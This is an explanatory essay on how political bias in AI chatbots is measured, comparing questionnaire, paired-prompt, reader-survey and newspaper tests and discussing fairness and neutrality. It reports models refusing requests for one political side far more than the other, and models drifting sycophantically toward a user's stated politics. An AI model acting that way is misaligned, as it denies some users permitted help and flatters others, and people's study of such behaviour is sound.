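The simplest method is to give a model a political questionnaire and score its answers like a person's. The Political Compass Test, online since 2001, has 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A formula turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian). Researchers have usually found that chatbots score as left-leaning and libertarian.

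Other studies use national questionnaires. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and other models statements from Danish candidate tests, which voters use to compare their views with those of candidates. The researchers concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) examine how much such a result depends on how the questionnaire is given. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other details. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average. But the scores shifted substantially with the language, the answer format, the phrasing of the instructions, and whether a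 model could reason in its own words before choosing an answer. A researcher who used only one version of the questionnaire could have placed the same model at a different point on the compass.

Debevc and colleagues also worked out the test's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. In their design, a model that picks answers at random scores at the exact center on average. A score near the center could therefore come from a moderate model or from one that barely responds to what the statements mean. They suspect that the smallest models they tested barely respond to the meaning, and an auditor who trusted the score would have called those models balanced.

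OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of what people do with chatbots. The objection is fair, since few users ask a model how strongly it agrees with a statement. A forced choice can still reveal a tendency that qualifications obscure in longer answers, but users read the longer answers.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic compares how a model handles requests from opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a procedure with four steps:

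1. Write two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one that favors Democratic healthcare policy and one that favors Republican healthcare policy.
2. Give each request to the model separately and collect one answer to each.
3. Have a grader model judge the two answers on three measures.
4. Average the results over all pairs, giving every pair the same weight.

The main measure is even-handedness, which requires similar depth, engagement and evidence in the answer for each side. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The second measure, opposing perspectives, is how often answers acknowledge the other side's arguments. The third is how often the model refuses to answer.

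Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests, which covered 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader and also one of the six models tested. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

The other measures gave different results. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views in 31% of its answers, almost as often as Grok 4 (34%) and Sonnet 4.5 (35%), although it was far less even-handed than either. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, at 46%. A higher figure isn't obviously better. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it, and a model that left that case out of every essay, whichever party the essay supported, would still be even-handed.

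Anthropic has since reported scores for newer models. In April 2026, its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave Opus 4.7 a score of 95% and Sonnet 4.6 a score of 96%. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic reported the 99% figure on October 14 for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from a machine-run news site, notes that five Anthropic pages do not state the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that figure.

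Those details matter because the change is small. On 1,350 pairs, a score of 95% means about 68 failures and 99% means about 14. The models may have improved, but a more lenient grader could produce the same change. Anthropic also published its prompts in 2025, so any developer could have trained on them since. When several models score 99%, the test can no longer show which is best.

The Stochastic Parrot ran its own 36 pairs, and judges from outside Anthropic found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This fits Anthropic's figure but hardly confirms it, because with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from 82% to 100%. Repeated requests were more informative about OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which declined to write an email to a neighbor in 7 of 10 attempts for the Republican side but only 1 of 10 for the Democratic side.

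### OpenAI's five slants

OpenAI varies the political slant of its test questions. For each of 100 topics, its researchers wrote five: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user claims the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

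A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer on the five kinds of bias in OpenAI's definition, then gives an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI wrote reference answers as examples of objectivity and used them to help develop the grading instructions. Even those answers didn't score 0, so an answer with a low score above 0 isn't necessarily flawed.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Nearly all models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. When the models were biased, they mostly stated opinions as their own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's anger.

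OpenAI's score measures how biased an answer is, but not which side it favors. Anthropic's even-handedness score likewise counts unequal pairs of answers without showing which side got the worse one. A federal official could not tell from either score alone whether a model leans left.

OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes, computer code and other nonpolitical material. If 5% of responses concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 0.2% of the political ones. The rate would still be low, but it depends on the score above which OpenAI counts a response as biased, which it doesn't state.

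### Asking readers what they see

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in those of seven.

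Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as the slant they saw in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. Elon Musk's company xAI promised unbiased answers, but readers rated its models the second most slanted. On average, readers' ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

The researchers then told the models to be neutral. Readers found the new answers less slanted and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them. One answer about the death penalty, for example, gave strong arguments from both sides and mentioned that the states disagree.

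An advantage of measuring perceived slant is that a company can't make bias disappear by redefining it, because the judges are readers who know nothing about its specification. But Hall concedes that readers can be wrong. They may see bias in an accurate answer, or none in a false but politely phrased one. Large surveys are also expensive to repeat for each new model, and when the study came out in 2025, he thought AI could not yet predict readers' perceptions accurately enough to replace them.

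### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post reused the researchers' questions and told each model to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade level (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Schaul, a reporter, took the place of the readers and checked by hand whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

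The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. The left-only rate was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93%. Arya comes from the right-wing social network Gab, which advertises its "conservative principles."

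To check consistency, the Post asked each model every question five times. It labeled these answers with an AI model that had agreed with the reporter's own labels 98% of the time. The shares of left and right arguments stayed about the same.

OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Google said that it could not reproduce its model's one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room to provide context.

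### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

The scores below come from four of these approaches. The last column is from the benchmark maker Vetto, which had an AI model play users with varied political views in conversations of 26 to 30 messages. Four grader models then judged whether the tested model had stayed neutral.

| Company | Perceived left slant (2025) | Even-handed pairs (Anthropic, 2025) | Only left-leaning arguments (Post, 2026) | Neutral in a long conversation (Vetto) |
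|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Weakest | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 30% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | Second strongest | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 72% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | – | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 57% (Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | Strongest | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 34% (GPT-5.5) |
| DeepSeek | Near neutral | – | 70% (V4 Pro) | – |

Changes in the models may explain some differences between columns. DeepSeek's answers looked neutral to readers in 2025, and a year later a newer DeepSeek model gave mostly left-leaning arguments. But the Post and Vetto tested the same versions of Gemini, Grok, Claude and GPT, and Gemini came first in one test and last in the other.

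The two tests probably disagree because they put different demands on a model. Gemini reliably mentions both sides when someone asks a short question. Vetto found that the most common failure was gradual drift toward the user's view under sustained pressure, which a test with one question and one answer can't detect. Anthropic lists this limitation among the caveats to its evaluation.

Suppose a model always answers yes, with reasons, when asked whether to abolish the death penalty, but writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request. It would do badly on the Post's test and well on Anthropic's. A model that always lists both sides of an issue but refuses to write persuasive essays for Republicans would pass the Post's test and fail Anthropic's. A third model describes both sides at length and then recommends the left-leaning policy every time. The Post would count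 all of its answers as balanced, though many readers would not.

Claude may resemble the first of these models. Opus 4.7 scored 95% on Anthropic's test two months before the Post found that Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers. The two results are compatible if Claude helps both sides equally well when they ask for help, but often presents only one side when it must answer a question in 30 words.

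### What happened when someone changed the Post's instructions

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is a detailed reply to the Post's method. It reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and then removed parts of the test. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
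| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 16% | 0% |

With the Post's full instructions, the author got results close to the published ones, including 38% for Opus 4.8, so OpenAI's failure to replicate the findings is weak evidence against them. But the instructions clearly affected the answers, even though none mentioned politics. One sentence told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged the models to argue for one side, although the experiments on single sentences were too small to be sure.

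The last row leaves out questions on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. One of these was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. A model that only argues against conquest isn't siding with Democrats, because most Republicans oppose it too. The percentages imply that 19 of the 30 questions remained, and that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in about two-thirds of its answers to the 11 excluded questions.

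The criticism is persuasive about these questions but less so about the word limit. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so 30 words are enough to do that. A short answer also shows what a model prioritizes when it can't include everything. But it doesn't show what the model would write with more space, whereas the Post's headline result was about chatbots in general.

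Mentioning both sides also proved to be a low bar. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored the answers to the 19 remaining questions more strictly. They found at least some preference for the left-leaning position in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Opus 4.8's. Under the looser rule, only 16% of the same GPT-5.5 answers had counted as one-sided. The newer models rated a tenth of GPT-5.5's answers as solidly left-wing overall, and most of the others that leaned left did so moderately.

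Part of any such tilt may come from the questions. One question was whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail," which makes it hard to defend the government's side without seeming to oppose freedom. The evidence can also favor one answer. The author argues that ample evidence shows tariffs do harm, and that most Republicans used to cite it. A model that repeats that evidence now may be scored as left-leaning, though it would have sounded conservative in 2015.

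### How much the wording and language matter

When the Post repeated a question, it usually got a similar answer, so its results were reliable in that sense. But repeating a question doesn't show whether a differently worded version would also get a similar answer. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics.

For every combination of model, language and topic, the researchers requested 10 passages arguing for a position, 10 arguing against it and 10 neutral ones, each with a differently worded prompt. They trained a program to tell the "for" passages from the "against" passages, then used it to find where the neutral passages fell between the two, which they call the neutral point. Because the model's own arguments define the ends of the scale, the researchers didn't have to decide which position was left-wing or where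 the center should be.

The wording of the prompt accounted for 88% of the variation in where individual neutral passages fell. The result held when the researchers turned off the randomness in how the models choose words, so the variation came from the prompts themselves. An auditor who repeated one prompt a hundred times would learn very little about this variation.

Of the remaining 12%, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. An auditor who switched from English to Greek would therefore usually see a bigger shift than one who switched to another company's model. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so there is no simple correction for a language such as Spanish. The 11 models also shifted in similar ways, which suggests a common cause. It could be the languages or the single set of translated prompts given to all the models, and the study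 can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The program's judgments are also less dependable than a person's. For individual passages, they correlated with human raters' judgments at only 0.31 to 0.37, while the human raters' judgments correlated with each other at 0.64. The program's averages for whole topics matched the human raters' averages considerably better, and the study's conclusions are based on those averages.

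In a second test, Amayuelas and colleagues used a grader model to compare "for" and "against" passages in a procedure modeled on Anthropic's. The grader rated 14.5% of the pairs unequal. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, and the same side got the better passages in all 11 models. A single average over the 14 topics would hide the imbalance on these three, and Anthropic's score is an average over 150 topics.

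### Control pairs and one-sided refusals

Two long answers always differ somewhat, even for reasons unrelated to politics. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in measuring the size of this non-political difference. It tested for bias between countries using scenarios in which one country commits an act, such as an illegal attack, against another. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in which country committed the act. Seven models had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, and defend each side.

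Half of the country pairs were in conflict or political tension, like Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States. The rest were controls, either real countries with no notable recent conflict, like France and Germany, or fictional ones, like Estrygon and Barataria. No model can have learned a bias against a fictional country, so any difference on the fictional pairs must be ordinary inconsistency.

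A grader model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers on five aspects, including loaded language, legal standards and who got the blame. It gave each aspect 0 to 3 points, for a maximum of 15. It judged every pair in both orders, because graders can favor the answer they read first.

All seven models treated pairs of countries in conflict or tension less evenly than control pairs. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Without the controls, the uneven treatment would have looked much larger. Qwen3.5-122B scored 4.96 on the conflict and tension pairs, but it also scored 2.85 on the control pairs. Rewording the opening sentence while keeping the same countries produced substantial differences, though swapping the countries added another 1.24 points.

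For some models, much of the gap came from one-sided refusals. A model might analyze an attack by one country but refuse the same task, or reject the scenario as factually wrong, when the roles were reversed. Discarding refusals would hide this unequal treatment, but counting them without reporting them separately could suggest that the model reasons differently about the two countries, when it had declined to reason about one of them. Abboud and colleagues therefore report scores with and without the pairs with one-sided refusals.

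These results concern countries, so they don't show how models treat American parties. But the same problem applies to Anthropic's test, whose published method has no control pairs. Some of the roughly 5% of pairs that Claude failed in 2025 may reflect ordinary variation rather than politics.

### How far graders agree

Several of these evaluations use an AI model to grade the answers. The most obvious objection is favoritism, since Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude and OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5. Anthropic has a reasonable reply, because its grader ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. Anthropic also repeated part of the grading with GPT-5 and with Opus 4.1. The original grader, Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgments and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

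These percentages are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. The six models' even-handedness scores average about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

or 82% of pairs. So 92% is a real improvement on chance but not close to perfect. If the human graders also passed about 90% of pairs, their 85% was barely better than chance.

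Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave each model. The correlation between the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave was 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing perspectives and 0.82 for refusals. But there were only six models, and one scored far below the others on even-handedness, so two graders could rank the top five quite differently on that measure and their scores would still be highly correlated.

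The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, which scored far below the other models. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that staff read some of the 250 prompts GPT-5 had graded and found that it sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it. It also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude graded both kinds of pair as failures. Claude's grading fits Anthropic's definition better, which requires similar depth and evidence in both answers, but Llama 4's score of 66% still partly reflects how strictly its grader read the instructions.

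The same question came up in the LessWrong post, where the two grader models disagreed mostly about answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. Fable 5 often counted these answers as presenting both sides, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

Changing the grader can also change the overall result by more than the differences companies report. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave the same pairs to three graders from different developers, the share judged even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, a gap of 11 points. Anthropic's scores for its Opus models rose by four points in 2026, from 95% to 99%. The graders did agree on which topics were worst and which side got the better answers, so a single grader's comparisons are more reliable than its absolute scores.

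Agreement between graders can't rule out a bias they share. If they had all learned from similar text that one side's arguments sound more reasonable, they would agree and all be wrong. Abboud and colleagues tested for one form of shared bias by hiding the countries' names from two graders, which changed the scores only slightly. This test is harder to apply to an essay on abortion, because it's harder to hide which side the essay supports.

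The comparison between companies has a separate weakness. Anthropic tested its Claude models with their usual hidden instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results. Testing without them may have lowered GPT-5's score, though Gemini still came first.

### What people actually ask

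Anthropic's complaint that the Post's test was unrealistic also applies to its own test. Many of its 1,350 pairs call for persuasive essays, stories or jokes. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often wanted to know, for instance, where candidates stood on an issue.

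Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day. Most people wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures, which get less news coverage, were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding. An evaluation built on national controversies such as abortion and gun control may reveal little about how a model describes two candidates for county judge.

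An artificial test can still be a good one. College students don't spend their days answering SAT questions, yet decades of studies have found that SAT scores predict their grades. Of the developers and researchers discussed here, only OpenAI also applied its grader to real conversations, and it published a single overall rate. Without more evidence from real conversations, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 99% on paired prompts treats its users more fairly than one that scores 95%.

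## Do the conflicts between definitions of test fairness carry over to AI neutrality?

Most definitions of an unbiased test compare scores or decisions with a criterion, such as college grades, and these definitions conflict when groups have different base rates. The same conflicts arise when a chatbot judges factual claims, because evidence can show which claims are well supported and so provides something close to a criterion. Questions about values have no such criterion, so people have proposed other standards for them, and those standards conflict for different reasons.

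### When evidence is the criterion

This example replaces the invented college's applicants with factual claims. Supporters of party A favor 100 claims, and supporters of party B favor another 100. The evidence supports 56 of A's claims and 32 of B's. When asked, a chatbot either endorses or rejects each claim.

A chatbot that made no mistakes would endorse 56 claims from A and 32 from B. B's supporters might object that it sides with A far more often, and ask for equal numbers. The developer could equalize them in several ways:

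| Endorsed from A | Endorsed from B | A's well-supported claims rejected | B's poorly supported claims endorsed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 32 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 44 | 44 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 56 | 56 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

If the chatbot endorses the same number of claims from each party, it makes at least 24 errors in 200 answers. If it endorses 44 from each, it is equally accurate in one sense, since it judges 88 of each party's 100 claims correctly. But all the errors favor B, because the chatbot rejects 12 true claims from the other party and endorses 12 false ones from B.

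A chatbot that makes ordinary mistakes runs into the same conflict. Let t be its chance of endorsing a well-supported claim, f its chance of endorsing a poorly supported one, and b the share of a party's claims that are well supported. The share of that party's claims it endorses is

t × b + f × (1 − b) = f + b × (t − f).

Suppose the chatbot is equally accurate for both parties, endorsing 90% of well-supported claims and 10% of poorly supported ones. It then endorses about 55% of party A's claims and 36% of party B's, because a larger share of A's claims are well supported. When the parties differ in this way, a chatbot that is equally accurate for both can endorse equal shares of their claims only if it endorses poorly supported claims as readily as well-supported ones.

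The calculation is the same whether A is the Democratic Party or the Republican Party, and in either case members of the other party will complain about the gap. Anyone drawn to equal endorsement can check whether they would still want it if the labels were swapped.

There is evidence of such a gap on social media. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied Community Notes, which lets X users write notes on posts they consider misleading. A note counts as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Of the helpful notes written between January 2023 and June 2024, 70% were on posts by Republicans, although Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample.

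A related study, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024), examined Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. They had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A neutral rule could therefore have produced very unequal suspensions, though the study couldn't rule out that bias also contributed. David Rand, who worked on both studies, said the basic point "would be the same" if liberals had shared more misinformation.

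Mosleh also reports a similar link between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets, which come from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments and cover 16 countries. But neither study gives the base rate for everything each party's supporters believe, and it isn't clear how anyone would list all those beliefs.

### Whoever picks the claims sets the base rates

The figures 56 and 32 depend on who drew up the list. X users often ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to check a post they doubt. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok judged 51% of those posts true, excluding those it called mixed or declined to judge. A list of posts with helpful Community Notes would contain far fewer true posts, because users write those notes to correct errors.

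Base rates also depend on how an auditor sorts the claims. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 35,014 statements rated by the fact-checking organizations PolitiFact and Snopes. False statements were 88% more likely than true ones to mention a Democratic politician and 26.5% less likely to mention a Republican one. But false statements that mentioned politicians were also more likely to favor Republicans, as an invented scandal about a Democrat would. An auditor who sorted claims by the party they mentioned could therefore get the opposite base rates from one who sorted them by the party they helped.

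Having someone else choose the claims doesn't remove the problem. *Request a Note* (2025) concludes that neither experts nor crowds can fully avoid political bias in choosing what to check. An auditor can remove the conflict by picking the same number of well-supported claims from each party, since equal accuracy then produces equal endorsement. Such a list can show whether a model treats comparable claims alike, but not how often an accurate model would agree with each party in ordinary use.

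The same doubt applies to the data developers use for training. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, on popular datasets meant to teach truthfulness. The reward models tended to lean left. This could be because left-leaning claims have better evidence behind them, or because the people who compiled the datasets picked truths that the left likes to mention.

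### Questions with no right answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should our city cap rents?" Evidence can help answer part of the question, such as how caps affect the housing supply, but it can't show how much a tenant's wish to stay in her home should count against a newcomer's chance of finding one. The definitions from Cleary, Thorndike, Cole and Linn all require a criterion, a measure of who succeeds, and that part of the question has none. Of the testing rules, only equal selection rates still makes sense, because it doesn't depend on who succeeds.

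Suppose that 60% of the city's residents favor a cap, 80% of economists oppose one, and the chatbot has room for ten sentences of argument. The main candidate standards would require different answers:

| Standard | What the chatbot would write |
|---|---|
| Symmetric treatment | Five sentences for each side |
| Proportional to public opinion | Six sentences for a cap, four against |
| Proportional to expert opinion | Two sentences for a cap, eight against |
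| Equal perceived slant | Whatever mix readers see as leaning neither way |
| Accounts each side would accept as its own | Each side's case as its own advocates would put it, however many sentences each needs |
| Abstention | No arguments, and perhaps only a statement of the current law |

Expert opinion is a good guide to the effects of rent caps, but economists have no special authority on how to weigh tenants' interests against newcomers', so the 80% figure is less decisive than it seems.

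If neutrality means matching public opinion, a developer must decide which public to match and on which questions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with their votes on Swiss referenda. The models agreed most with left parties on the questionnaire and with centrist parties on the referenda. A model tuned to match the public on general principles could therefore still differ from it on concrete proposals. Two of the models were neutral between left and right on the referenda but heavily favored the status quo. They voted no on 83% to 94% of the referenda, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals.

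Abstention is the easiest standard to meet and the least useful to the person asking. In Abboud and colleagues' study of international conflicts, the model GPT-OSS-120B often refused both versions of a scenario. It refused just one version in 3.8% of pairs, so its refusals rarely treated the two countries differently.

### An answer both sides approve of

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, proposed a way to measure whether an answer is acceptable to both sides of an issue. They score each answer by its average approval from each side, then discard any answer if another scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one whose two scores are closest. Without the discarding step, an answer that everybody hated equally would count as neutral.

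In one study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 value-laden issues, such as abortion and gun control. The study's scale runs from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval), with 0.5 as neutral.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
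| GPT-5.4 with one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 by default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 by default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Both sides approved of the answer with a paragraph for each side only about 0.06 less than they approved of an answer that agreed with them. Grok's default answers were just as even but less popular, and they passed the first step on only one of the 20 issues.

This is the best evidence so far that people who disagree about an issue can agree about an answer. But the approval was mild. On this scale 0.75 means "agree", and the balanced answer scored below that with both sides. Approval was also much weaker on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval dropped by 26% when the answer included the other side's case. "There are not two sides of this coin," one participant wrote of school vouchers.

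Approval is also a poor substitute for truth, because both sides may approve of an answer that contains an error they share. Stray and colleagues suggest that the need to satisfy opposing sides will encourage accuracy, but their study doesn't test this on disputes of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They chose questions of value, such as whether to support carbon taxes.

### False balance

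False balance means giving a poorly supported claim the same standing as a well-supported one. A chatbot that wrote one paragraph on the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism, and another arguing that they do, would be symmetric but misleading. A chatbot can avoid this by following the evidence on facts and treating the sides symmetrically on values, but only if someone can tell facts from values. Critics of AI companies suspect them of passing off their own values as settled facts.

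*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) shows how easily questions of fact and value can be confused. Hagendorff argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, and that neutrality isn't desirable. Part of his argument is factual, since an honest model will contradict people who deny climate change. The rest depends on which values developers choose, because they train models to avoid harm and unfairness but not to honor loyalty, authority or tradition, which conservatives tend to weigh more heavily.

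The factual part is an argument about base rates, and it justifies unequal endorsement where the evidence is good. The part about values describes a choice that developers could have made differently, and it does not justify unequal endorsement because no evidence shows that fairness outranks loyalty.

A sound measurement can still leave the value judgment open. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, reports that when researchers asked image models for financial analysts, women appeared in only 16% of the pictures, although they hold 44% of those jobs in the United States. Anyone can check those numbers, but they don't settle whether the pictures should match today's workforce or show men and women equally often. Smith also reports that ChatGPT understood some varieties of English less well than others. Calling that a flaw takes a much weaker value judgment, since hardly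 anyone wants a chatbot to misunderstand its users.

Researchers who test for false balance have to make such judgments themselves. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, asked models about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a good answer would be direct, without balancing different viewpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers. That looks like false balance if the question is about slavery, but the declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, which American law doesn't guarantee. A model that gave both sides of that question would be doing what the rent example seems to require. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of desired answers was subjective.

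### Where the comparison with tests breaks down

When a college has 100 places and more than 100 applicants, admitting one person means turning away another. A chatbot can write a good speech for a tenant and another for her landlord without either losing anything. Much of the anger over tests came from scarcity, so helping opposing sides equally should be an easier part of AI neutrality. The conflict over factual claims remains, though, because it never depended on scarcity. Readers' attention is also limited, and someone who reads only the first sentence of an answer will see only the side that comes first.

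People can change their political views, and a party whose claims often turn out to be false can stop making them, which will raise its base rate of true claims. Applicants can't change their race. This difference weakens the case for equal results between parties, but it doesn't justify treating their supporters worse. Title VII, for instance, protects religion even though people can change it.

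Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, questions how sharp the contrast is, since some research suggests that political orientation is partly biological. He is more worried that social norms against political bias are weaker than those against racial bias, which makes political bias harder to notice. He describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans chose between two students for a scholarship, and most picked the student from their own party even when the other had higher grades. A hiring model that learned this preference from past decisions would be classifying people, so the testing definitions would apply in full.

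A chatbot can also qualify a claim or correct a question instead of just answering it right or wrong. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that fixed-choice questionnaires rule out balance because the model has to agree or disagree. When the model in that study could answer freely, it presented several perspectives on all 84 prompts. Yet a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, placed nearly all of those answers slightly on the Republican side. That model's neutrality depends on whether one looks at its text, which is all users see, or its internal activity.

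Users can also change a chatbot's answers by stating their politics, whereas a student can't change the questions on the SAT that way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six left-leaning models moved right when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican. The models that had leaned furthest left moved most. The paper takes this as a sign that their usual lean is partly sycophancy toward the kind of person who runs such audits. That may be right, but a model that starts further left also has more room to move right, and the paper's finding covers only six models. Either way, a single score for a model doesn't show how its answers change with the user.

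People can also choose a different model. In an experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could pick a left-leaning or a right-leaning fact-checking bot. 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot, and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Both bots labeled most headlines correctly, though the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate, so people lost little accuracy by choosing the bot that shared their politics. They might lose more on questions that are harder to check than a headline.

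### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some viewpoints reject. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is also a view. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. In practice, developers also rely on data and ratings from people with political views, and a model that is neutral on average may still sometimes give a biased answer.

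They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques for approximating it:

| Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds information people may need |
| Avoidance | Offering related facts without answering | Confuses users, and the facts may seem to endorse a side |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Someone must decide which are reasonable |
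| Output transparency | Labeling a biased answer as biased | The answer may still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | Rules out personal advice |
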